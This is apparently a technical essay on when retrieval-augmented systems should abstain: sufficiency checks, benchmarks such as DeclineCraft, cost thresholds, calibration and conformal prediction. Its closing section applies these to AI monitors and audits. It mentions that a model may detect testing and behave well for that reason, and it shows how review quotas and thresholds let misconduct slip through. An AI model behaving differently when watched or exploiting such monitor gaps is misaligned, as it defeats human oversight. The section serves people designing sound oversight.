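Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, σ is the same function that turns a reranker's score into a probability, and the system abstains when the risk is too high. For GPT and Gemini, the confidence comes from asking the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. On HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two articles, combining the sufficiency label with confidence beat confidence alone by more than 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the system answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma, the gain exceeded 10 points when the system answered only the questions with the lowest risk. On Musique, a harder dataset where Gemma got only 18% right, the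 sufficiency label did not improve the results.

Confidence in an answer cannot replace a check on the passages. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses questions about invented news, which no model can answer from training. Four methods that judge a finished answer ranked a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A check on the passages can also run before the model writes anything, so the system avoids generating an answer it would throw away.

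Joren and colleagues tried once to train a model to abstain. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the passages were insufficient. Abstention instead fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. The other 1,600 examples had probably taught the model always to answer, since training without any "I don't know" examples reduced abstention to zero.

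All the questions in these larger tests have an answer, because Joren and colleagues used only the answerable part of Musique and left out FreshQA's questions with false premises. Whenever the passages were insufficient, retrieval had therefore failed, and a better search might have found enough evidence. The results don't show what models do when no search could succeed.

### DeclineCraft

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests that case with the video game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding items and creatures. The search covers the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, with 2,642 pages split into 11,612 passages. The unanswerable questions come from 170 pages that players created after that date. UAEval4RAG similarly takes questions from later news, but it tests whether a system stays within its documents. DeclineCraft also lets models use what they learned in training,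 so a question counts as unanswerable only if the answer should be in neither the documents nor the model's training data.

Each question opens with a short scene that a language model wrote from old pages, such as a player riding across the plains and jumping a fence. The rest of the question concerns a fact from either an old page or a new one. The search therefore finds plenty of material related to the scene even when the fact is missing. A second model checked every question against the old pages. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro then read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 that were malformed. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. Once the names of game items were removed, a classifier could hardly tell the two kinds apart by their wording (AUROC 0.57).

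The researchers also asked the 300 questions without any documents, to check whether models had seen the new pages in training. GPT-OSS 120B did best, answering 19.8% correctly, although its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the pages existed. It was presumably guessing from older rules of the game, and a correct guess still counts as a failure to abstain.

One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The old wiki lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but copper was added in July 2025. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the passages list only the other four materials and do not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without documents, made up a value of 8 (the correct value is 4). Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and so would provide 0 points. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro call this a premise denial and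 score it separately. Rejecting a premise is a good answer when the premise is false, but Qwen3 32B had no grounds to do so here, because an item missing from an old wiki may exist today. A user who has just seen the item in the game will notice the error, but a software agent that passes the answer on may not.

The evaluation covered 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before answering), for a total of 40 configurations. An AI judge sorted the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70 replies. The table gives averages over the configurations.

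| Search | Correct abstention | Premise denial | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 32.4% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 13.8% | 97.3% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | 97.9% | 69.3% |

A single search improved every measure, and the rise in correct abstention was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. When the model could search again after judging the passages insufficient, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose in none. The extra searches raised accuracy by less than one point. If all errors count the same, they help overall only when fewer than about 7% of the questions have no answer.

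Searching again can make an answer worse. GPT-OSS 120B was asked for the types of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. After one search, it correctly replied that the passages do not mention the creature. After further searches, it found the page on an older creature, the Magma Cube, claimed that people sometimes call it a Sulfur Cube, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

Thinking reduced correct abstention by 14 points on average when models had no documents. It turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. With one search, the average effect was close to zero, because thinking raised correct abstention by about 12 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by about as much in the other seven. If premise denials counted as abstentions, the finding about thinking without documents would change, but the effects of searching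 would remain.

Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models abstained more reliably. The differences between individual models were far greater than the effect of any search method. After one search, Gemma 4 31B with thinking turned off abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next abstained on 13% of the unanswerable questions. The test included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini but none of the strongest current models.

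Three other models were trained specifically to abstain, and they mostly abstained more on all questions, whether answerable or not. Trust-Align 3B reached 89% correct abstention, up from 36% for its base model, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. DeclineCraft's rules put it at a disadvantage because its developers had trained it to answer only from documents.

A stricter instruction has much the same effect. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro gave six models one passage per question and told them to answer only from that passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, so they can evidently detect that an answer is missing. They also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, often rightly, because only 46% of those questions came with the passage that contained the answer. Such an instruction suits an assistant that should answer only from the city's own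 pages, but it would make a general assistant decline too many questions it could answer from its training.

### How a better search can worsen abstention

Repeated searching changes several things at once, so Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro also varied the search one part at a time. In one test, eight models received between one and ten passages from a single search:

| Passages | Correct abstention | Answer accuracy |
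|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

Another test kept the number of passages at five and compared six search methods, averaging the results over 12 models. In query rewriting, a language model turns the question into three short search queries, and the system adds their results to those from the original question.

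| Search method | Correct abstention | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Keywords and embeddings combined | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Combined, with query rewriting | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Combined, with reranking | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Combined, with rewriting and reranking | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Plain keyword search found the fewest answers and led to the most correct abstentions. Adding both rewriting and reranking lowered correct abstention for all 12 models. This agreement is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the models all read the same passages. Only 3 of the 60 comparisons within a single model were statistically significant. If these differences are real, adding both steps raises accuracy by 1.3 points and lowers correct abstention by 4.9 points, which is worthwhile if fewer than about a fifth of the questions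 have no answer.

Sharma and Lall (2026), in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, found that reranking had a larger effect in a different setting, an agent that has to remember long conversations. A similarity search picks 30 earlier messages, a reranker may reorder them, and a language model answers from the top few. The rerankers were the decision model Jev and the general model GPT-4o mini. The test had 778 ordinary questions and 209 adversarial ones, for which the correct reply is that nobody mentioned the matter.

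| Selection | Abstains correctly, 3 messages | Accuracy, 3 messages | Abstains correctly, up to 20 messages | Accuracy, up to 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 63.6% | 59.9% | 47.8% | 76.1% |
| Reranked by Jev | 54.1% | 77.2% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| Reranked by GPT-4o mini | 48.8% | 77.6% | 53.1% | 78.0% |

With three messages, reranking raised accuracy by more than 17 points but lowered correct abstention by 10 to 15 points. In four other conversations, Jev lowered correct abstention by 11 points. With up to 20 of the 30 messages, the rerankers led to slightly more abstention than similarity search, a reversal of between 3 and 11 questions out of 209. Sharma and Lall planned their accuracy tests in advance but treated the abstention results as exploratory.

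### Searching for what nobody can know

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied unanswerable questions that a careful reader can spot without searching. Some are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup?"), some have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the state). The test pairs 594 such questions with 594 similar answerable ones.

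Giving nine models a search tool raised their accuracy on answerable questions from about 56% to 69% but lowered correct abstention from about 54% to 48%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which lost more than 30 points. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. The trend is clearer with repeated searching. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, but its abstention kept getting worse.

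This seems to contradict DeclineCraft, where the first search greatly improved abstention. The questions probably explain the difference. If a model has no information about copper horse armour, a page that lists every other kind gives it a reason to abstain. But it can identify a question about the 2030 World Cup as unanswerable without searching, so pages about past World Cups only add names to choose from.

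Xie and colleagues also had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all of a question's classified documents supported an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when all of them indicated there was none. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of those retrieved, since people rarely write about what nobody knows. The comparison does not prove that the documents caused the abstentions, because questions with such documents may also be easier to recognise as flawed.

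A direct test gave a much smaller effect. For each question, Xie and colleagues added ten documents to the collection stating that the question had no answer. Correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suspect that the new documents ranked too low or that other documents outnumbered them. Prompt changes worked better. Telling the models that they may abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question is answerable raised correct abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. For the city's parking pages, a page saying "we do not publish overnight prices" would help only if the search ranked it among the few pages the model reads.

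### When the evidence is wrong

Abstention prompts have a limit that better wording is unlikely to remove. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) asked three small models the same questions with different sets of five passages. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. In the "missing" version, all five passages were hard distractors without the answer. In the "misleading" version, one was the correct passage with the answer replaced by a wrong one. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", Setiawan changed only the singer's name, from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

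The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% on average when the evidence was misleading (14% to 74%, depending on the model and dataset). They repeated the planted name in 63% of those misled answers and gave the correct one in only 3%. Asking them to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

The altered passage is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because it contains a plausible answer. The models followed their instructions correctly, but they had been told to check the wrong thing. Nothing in the other four passages contradicts the planted name, so a careful person who did not know the song would also answer "Anne Archer". Detecting the error requires knowledge from outside the passages.

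Setiawan tried to supply that knowledge from the model's memory. The system asked the model the question again without passages and abstained if the two answers conflicted. This cut the share of questions it answered from misleading evidence to 13.3%, but it also cut the share it answered when all the passages were good from 79% to 33%. A version that used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory did somewhat better, answering 14.0% of the questions with misleading evidence and 55% of those with only good passages. Small models store too little knowledge for this to work well. A larger model, or a second search in an independent collection, might do better, but Setiawan tested neither.

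### Plausible passages or too many passages

Researchers have offered two explanations for why a better or longer search does harm. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that plausible passages raise the model's confidence. The other explanation is that each extra passage gives the model another chance to find something that looks like an answer.

The number of passages does not fully explain the differences in correct abstention. In DeclineCraft, correct abstention ranged from 49.8% to 59.4% depending on the search method, with five passages each time. In the memory study, it ranged from 49% to 64% with three messages each time. Going from one passage to ten lowered correct abstention only from 58.5% to 49.9%, so most of the failures already occurred with a single passage. If every passage had the same independent chance of causing a model to answer, correct abstention with ten passages would have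 been about 0.5% (0.585¹⁰).

A third possibility, that the most tempting distractor causes most of the failures to abstain, fits both sets of results better. A reranker moves that distractor into the top three, so abstention falls. When the model reads 20 of the 30 messages, the distractor is usually among them whichever method chose the order, so reranking makes little difference. This would also explain why reading more messages greatly lowered abstention with similarity search but not with GPT-4o mini's ranking, which had already put the distractor near the top. But this is still a guess made after seeing the data. On the 30 unanswerable questions of LongMemEval, Sharma and Lall's other benchmark, reading 20 messages instead of 3 raised correct abstention from 43% to 70% with similarity search.

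These studies cannot show whether confidence is the mechanism, because none of them tracks a model's confidence on the same question as passages are added. They also cannot explain why repeated searching does harm, because it changes the queries, adds passages and has the model assess its own evidence all at once. A better experiment would start with a no-answer query and five passages. One test would replace a passage with a more misleading distractor, keeping the total at five. A separate test would add five passages on unrelated subjects, which increases the number without adding misleading ones.

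## Setting the threshold for saying nothing

A score gap, a no-answer margin and a sufficiency check each produce a number, but the system still needs a threshold below which it abstains. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. It also depends on how many queries have an answer and how many candidates the system searches, so a threshold that worked in testing can fail in use even if the model stays the same.

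### Weighing a wrong answer against a needless abstention

Suppose the system has an answer with probability p of being right. A wrong answer costs C_w, and abstaining when the answer would have been right costs C_a. The expected cost of answering is (1 − p) · C_w, and the expected cost of abstaining is p · C_a. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − p) · C_w < p · C_a, or equivalently p > C_w / (C_w + C_a).

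In the parking example, a wrong overnight price might lead to a fine, while a needless abstention only means the visitor has to phone the garage. If the city assigns these errors losses of 9 and 1, the system should answer only when p is above 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. At p = 0.85, the expected loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for answering and 0.85 for abstaining. At p = 0.95, it is 0.45 for answering and 0.95 for abstaining.

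C. K. Chow derived the original rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's version applies the same penalty to every abstention, including those that prevent a mistake. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer and 1 for any abstention, the threshold is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89, almost the same as before. The fixed penalty suits a system that passes every declined query to paid staff, while the version described first suits a system for which "the collection does not give this price" is a good reply when it is true.

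The rule works with inexact probability estimates as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96.

Telling a language model how its answers will be scored may not be enough for it to decide well when to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Kalai and others later proposed stating a threshold t in the prompt, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer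 or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although the larger reward for abstaining should have raised it. The models barely used the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct.

Larger models respond more to the threshold, t. According to Moon, four frontier models in an earlier test abstained more as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse than a system that always abstains. Developers should therefore apply the threshold outside the model, to a probability they have checked.

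### Turning scores into probabilities

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are accurate. Raw scores are seldom accurate probabilities. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested rerankers and decision models on TREC web searches and found none whose output matched the probability that a person would judge a document relevant.

Developers can correct the scores with a labelled set. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before converting it to a probability:

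p = σ(s/T)

A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. Platt scaling also adds an offset:

p = σ(a · s + b)

In both cases, a program picks the values that give the lowest yes/no loss on the labelled examples. The offset matters for rankers because their training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Suppose candidates with a score of 0 are relevant 10% of the time. Temperature scaling turns a score of 0 into 50% whatever T is, while Platt scaling with b = −2.2 gives the correct 10%. If a is 0.5, a score of 4 becomes σ(−0.2) = 0.45, and a candidate needs a score of 8.8 to reach 0.9, so a system with costs of 9 and 1 can use 8.8 as its threshold.

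Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never falls as the score rises. It can fit irregular patterns but needs more labelled data, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The guide also warns that, for models that rate chatbot replies, the same score can correspond to different probabilities for different kinds of prompt. Retrievers have the same problem when each query adds its own offset to the scores, because a single b cannot correct every offset.

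Rescaling keeps scores in the same order, so it cannot make them better at ranking relevant documents above irrelevant ones. *Beyond Ranking* fitted Platt scaling on queries from 2019 and used it to decide how many documents to keep for queries from 2021. For the reranker bge-reranker-v2-m3, keeping the top 20 documents gave an F1 of 0.511. A score threshold tuned on the 2019 queries gave 0.557, and a rule based on the rescaled probabilities gave 0.566. Rescaling therefore improved little on a tuned threshold, and both fell well short of the 0.743 that the best possible cut-off for each query would have given.

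### Choosing a point on the risk–coverage curve

Developers can also choose a threshold without probabilities. They run the system on labelled queries, try many thresholds, and record the coverage and risk (the share of given answers that are wrong) at each one. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports both figures for SABER, a RAG system, shown here with Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

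| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers per 100 queries | Right answers per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 22.8 | 61.2 |
| 0.10 | 81.2% | 25.2% | 20.5 | 60.7 |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 23.2% | 18.0 | 59.8 |
| 0.30 | 74.3% | 21.0% | 15.6 | 58.7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 removes 2.4 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones per 100 queries. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer given and 1 for each right answer withheld, this removes 21.6 in penalties and adds 1.1. With these penalties, raising the threshold lowers the total penalty as long as more than a tenth of the answers it removes are wrong, which is Chow's rule applied to a group of answers. About 70% of the answers removed here were wrong, so 0.30 is still much too low.

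A strict threshold can make the system abstain on almost every question. Moon had each model answer 500 trivia questions, then asked it in a new chat whether its answer was correct and rescaled its probability of "yes" with isotonic regression. At a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. At 0.9, they answered 4% and got 89% right. Their average score at 0.9 was only 0.001 points above that of a system that always abstains. If no threshold gives both acceptable risk and useful coverage, the developer needs a better signal.

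### When fewer queries have an answer

Test sets often contain as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones. *You Only Pass Once* (2026), for example, tests abstention on 1,000 questions of each kind per dataset. Real queries may have a very different mix, and a probability that was accurate on the test set will then be wrong.

The correction uses odds, which are p/(1 − p). If π is the base rate, then

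new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Suppose that on a calibration set where half the queries have an answer, a certain score means an 80% probability that the query has one. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. If only 5% of real queries have an answer, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 5/95, or 1/19. The odds for the same score become 4/19 = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.21/1.21 = 0.17.

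Counting queries gives the same result. If 80 of 500 answerable queries and 20 of 500 no-answer queries get this score, 80% of the queries with this score have an answer. Among 1,000 real queries, 50 have an answer and 950 do not. At the same rates, 8 of the 50 and 38 of the 950 get this score, so 8 of the 46 queries with this score, or about 17%, have an answer.

For a 90% probability at the new base rate, the system needs odds of 9 × 19 = 171 on the old scale, or a probability of 0.994. With Platt scaling, the developer can make the whole correction by subtracting ln 19, about 2.9, from b. When Dinzinger and colleagues moved rescaled rerankers to queries with more relevant passages, the rerankers needed a correction in the opposite direction.

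The formula assumes that only the mix of answerable and no-answer queries has changed, and that each type still gets the same range of scores as before. If visitors start asking about a new tram line, the scores for both types may shift, and the developer then needs new labels.

The developer also has to estimate the new base rate, usually by labelling a random sample of real queries. If 10 of 200 have an answer, the true share could be anywhere from about 2.7% to 9%, which puts the corrected probability between 0.10 and 0.28. That is imprecise, but enough to show that the system should abstain at a threshold of 0.9. (A 5% base rate would be odd for a city's help pages, but monitors often look for much rarer events.)

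### When the collection grows

The risk of a false match also grows with the number of candidates, as it did with separate yes/no judgments. If every irrelevant candidate has the same independent probability f of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of N passes is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f = 0.1% and 1,000 irrelevant candidates, the chance of any false match is 1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%. The last column of the table gives the error rate per candidate that would keep this chance at 5%.

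| Irrelevant candidates | Chance of at least one match at f = 0.1% | Rate needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.0005% |

If a city's search tool returns a false match for one in ten queries that have no answer when tested on 100 pages, it would do so for nearly all of them once the city loads 10,000 pages, with the same model and threshold. A stricter threshold would fix this, but it would also reject more relevant pages.

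False matches matter less when a relevant page exists, because that page may still rank first. Suppose a system searches 1,000 pages for each of 1,000 queries. Half the queries have one relevant page, which the system accepts 80% of the time, so it accepts about 400 relevant pages. Suppose it also accepts 1,000 irrelevant pages across all the queries. Good ranking can push the irrelevant pages down for the 500 answerable queries, but the other 500 have no relevant page to rank above them.

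Real candidates are not independent. If the city has ten nearly identical pages about Harbour Street, they will tend to pass or fail together. The chance of at least one false match is then lower than the formula suggests, but a failure can produce several false matches that appear to confirm each other. It is safer to measure how often false matches occur by running known no-answer queries against the full collection, and to repeat the test as the collection grows.

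### Conformal prediction

A tuned threshold comes with no guarantee about future queries. Conformal prediction sets a threshold that does carry one, even if the scores are poor. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, use it to decide which retrieved snippets a language model should read:

1. Collect n snippets that are known to be relevant to their queries, and give each one a nonconformity score, which is high when the snippet looks unlike a relevant one. They use 1 minus the cosine similarity between query and snippet.
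2. Choose α, the share of relevant snippets the system may lose.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new query, keep every snippet whose score is at or below the threshold. These snippets form the prediction set.

With 99 relevant snippets and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.38, the system keeps snippets with a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. A new relevant snippet is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and the first 90 are within the threshold, so the system keeps a relevant snippet at least 90% of the time.

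This argument requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Random samples from the same stream of queries meet this requirement, but calibration queries from last year may not if people now ask about different things.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two collections of news documents. On one, NeuCLIR, keeping the top 30 snippets retained only 76% of the relevant ones. A fixed cosine threshold of 0.50 also retained 76% on average, but the share varied widely between queries. The conformal thresholds met their targets for retaining relevant snippets on both collections. With a 90% target, the embedding version removed 35% of the NeuCLIR text, and answer F1 rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70. A language model supplied the relevance labels and people checked a tenth of them, so the guarantee is only as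 reliable as the model's labels.

*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) also uses conformal prediction, setting a threshold on retrieval scores with 5,000 calibration samples from Natural Questions. *CAS* (2026) applies it to agents that search.

### Why an empty set does not prove that no answer exists

If no candidate passes the threshold, the prediction set is empty, which some researchers treat as a sign that nothing fits. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025), for example, uses empty sets to flag possible outliers that belong to none of the known classes. This signal can be useful, but the conformal guarantee does not cover this interpretation of an empty set.

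The guarantee covers only cases that have a right answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) points out that an empty set is always a mistake in such cases. With α = 0.1, the method may leave out the right answer in 10% of cases, and in some of those the set is empty. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), almost 19% of the sets were empty on a breast cancer dataset in which every case had a correct label. A developer can produce more empty sets by raising α, without changing the queries or the collection.

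Suppose that 900 of 1,000 queries have an answer, and that the system returns an empty set for 8% of those and for 40% of the other 100. It then returns 72 + 40 = 112 empty sets, and only 36% of them are for queries without an answer. The other 60 queries without an answer get irrelevant results, such as the overnight prices of the Station Road garage.

Developers can use the same argument about positions to limit false alarms by calibrating on no-answer queries. They run 99 such queries against the full collection, record the top relevance score from each search, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest. If the system answers only when its top score is above the threshold, the chance that it answers a new no-answer query is at most 5%, provided that the new query is exchangeable with the 99. If the calibration queries have only easy distractors, the threshold will be too low. The guarantee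 does not limit misses.

A different approach suits systems that choose from a fixed stock of answers, such as a help desk's standard replies. Ordinary conformal sets can contain only answers, or labels, that have already appeared in the data. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of all new cases need an unseen label, so a method designed to include the right label 90% of the time can do so at most 50% of the time. The paper's method tests whether the label could be new and, if so, adds a "joker" to the set to represent all unseen labels. The test builds on the Good–Turing estimate. If 50 of 1,000 past questions each had an answer that no other question needed, about 5% of future questions will need an answer that is not yet in the stock.

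### Limiting the average cost of mistakes

Conformal risk control extends the idea from losing the right answer to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold λ rises. For abstention, the loss L can be 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, sets out the procedure. The developer picks the lowest λ for which

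[L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, again if the data are exchangeable. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result on the new case. With 199 labelled queries and α = 5%, the system may give at most 9 wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. With fewer than 19 queries, no threshold satisfies the condition, even if the system makes no mistakes.

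The threshold can be set to limit wrong answers as a share of all queries. The share of wrong answers among those the system gives can be higher. If 5% of all queries get a wrong answer and the system answers only half the queries, 10% of its answers are wrong. A system that always abstains meets any such limit because it gives no answers.

The guarantee is also an average, so it can hide bad results for some kinds of query. Manoharan (2026), in *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval*, combined four collections on finance, COVID-19, scientific claims and nutrition, and measured the share of top results that came from the wrong collection. It ranged from 1% to 63% depending on the subject. A single conformal threshold kept the average within its limit, but the worst subject exceeded that limit in all 1,000 repetitions of the calibration. Manoharan's system instead guesses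 each query's subject, applies a separate threshold for each subject, and returns nothing when it cannot meet the limit. It never exceeded a limit in the same 1,000 repetitions. For the worst subject, however, it could only guarantee a looser limit, such as 40%, compared with the original share of 63%.

Hard distractors can break the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, split each answer into claims and removed those that scored below a conformal threshold. When they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but it also made the threshold stricter, which left many more answers with no claims. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct,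 although every question in this study came with a text sufficient to answer it.

### Reusing a threshold on other data

All these methods assume that the labelled queries resemble the ones the system will receive. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, November 2026), a study of RAG on small offline devices, shows how much can go wrong when they don't. It compares three signals for telling answerable from unanswerable questions, and the table gives the AUROC of each.

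| Signal | SQuAD 2.0 | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Reranker score | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| No-answer margin of a question-answering model | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The no-answer margin was the best signal on SQuAD and the reranker score was the worst, but their positions were reversed on MS MARCO, a dataset of real web searches. A developer who chose the margin because of its SQuAD result would put 30% of MS MARCO pairs in the wrong order, compared with 17% for the reranker score.

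Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that each winner had an advantage, since the question-answering model was trained on SQuAD and the reranker on MS MARCO. The kind of question may matter too. SQuAD's unanswerable questions were written to closely match their paragraphs, which makes similarity a poor guide to whether a question can be answered. Two datasets are not enough to separate these explanations. The SQuAD test set was also small, with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions on the same topics, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.63 could be due to chance, though the drop in the margin's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.70 is less likely to be.

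A developer who moves to new data therefore has to choose both the signal and the threshold again. Even a signal with the same AUROC on both datasets could need different thresholds, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For offline devices, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis suggest sending calibration data or thresholds with each new set of documents.

Moon measured the effect of keeping the old calibration. With probabilities calibrated on TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, another set of short factual questions, and scored worse than if they had always abstained. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA did less harm, because the mismatch made the models abstain too often.

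Recalibration does not need many labels. Moon scored OLMo 3 7B's right answers as 1, wrong answers as −3 and abstentions as 0. With a threshold of 0.75, the average score was −0.89 without rescaling, −0.04 after rescaling with 100 labelled questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.04 with 2,540. Always abstaining would score 0, so 200 labels were enough to make answering worthwhile.

Developers need a separate test to show that the threshold works, and a small test proves very little. In *MARO* (2026), a system for questions about Korean policy reports refused all ten unanswerable questions in one run, but its true refusal rate could still be as low as 72%. To show with 95% confidence that a system answers fewer than 1% of no-answer queries, a developer would need to test about 300 of them and find that the system answers none.

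## Monitors and audits that may have nothing to find

AI companies use monitors, usually language models, to read transcripts of what other models have done and flag those that need attention. They also audit models before release by having a person or an auditing agent test each model and report any suspected hidden behaviour. Both tasks are searches, and often the right result is that there is nothing to report. A million transcripts may contain only ten that a monitor should flag, or none, so base rates and the size of the collection matter even more here than for a city's parking pages.

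| Part of the search | Parking question | Monitor | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | What does overnight parking cost? | Which transcripts show misconduct? | What hidden behaviour does this model have? |
| Collection | The city's 10,000 pages | The week's transcripts | Every behaviour the model might have |
| Candidate | A page | A transcript | A hypothesis about the model |
| Retriever | Embedding search | A cheap scan of all transcripts | Test conversations that suggest hypotheses |
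| Reranker | A slower model | A stronger model or a human reviewer | Further tests of each hypothesis |
| Null answer | "The pages do not give this price" | "No misconduct this week" | "No hidden behaviour" |
| Retrieval failure | The right page ranks 140th | A bad transcript gets a low score | No test triggers the behaviour |

A null answer is harder to verify in an audit than in a search. The city could confirm that the price is missing by reading all 10,000 pages, but nobody can list every behaviour a model might have. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, whereas the parking pages stay the same when someone searches them.

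### A queue that is always full

Suppose a company's models produce a million transcripts a week. A monitor gives each one a suspicion score, and the company sends the top 1% to human reviewers. The reviewers get 10,000 transcripts every week, even in weeks when no model did anything wrong, so they can't tell from the length of the queue how much misconduct there was.

Reviewers can correct for this by judging each transcript on its own merits, but if they wrongly confirm 0.5% of 10,000 harmless transcripts, they will report 50 incidents in a week that had none. The quota also fails when misconduct is common. If a faulty update causes misconduct in 30,000 transcripts, the queue still holds only 10,000, so at least 20,000 bad transcripts go unread.

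A fixed score threshold would let the review queue shrink in weeks with few problems and grow in weeks with many. But it requires scores that mean the same thing every week, and a monitor trained only to rank transcripts does not provide them. With a quota, the company knows how many reviewers to hire, and they always read the most suspicious transcripts. A company that keeps the quota should track how many transcripts the reviewers confirm.

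### Ten bad transcripts in a million

Now suppose 10 of the million transcripts show misconduct, and the monitor uses a threshold that detects 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 of the 10 bad transcripts and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 flagged transcripts show misconduct.

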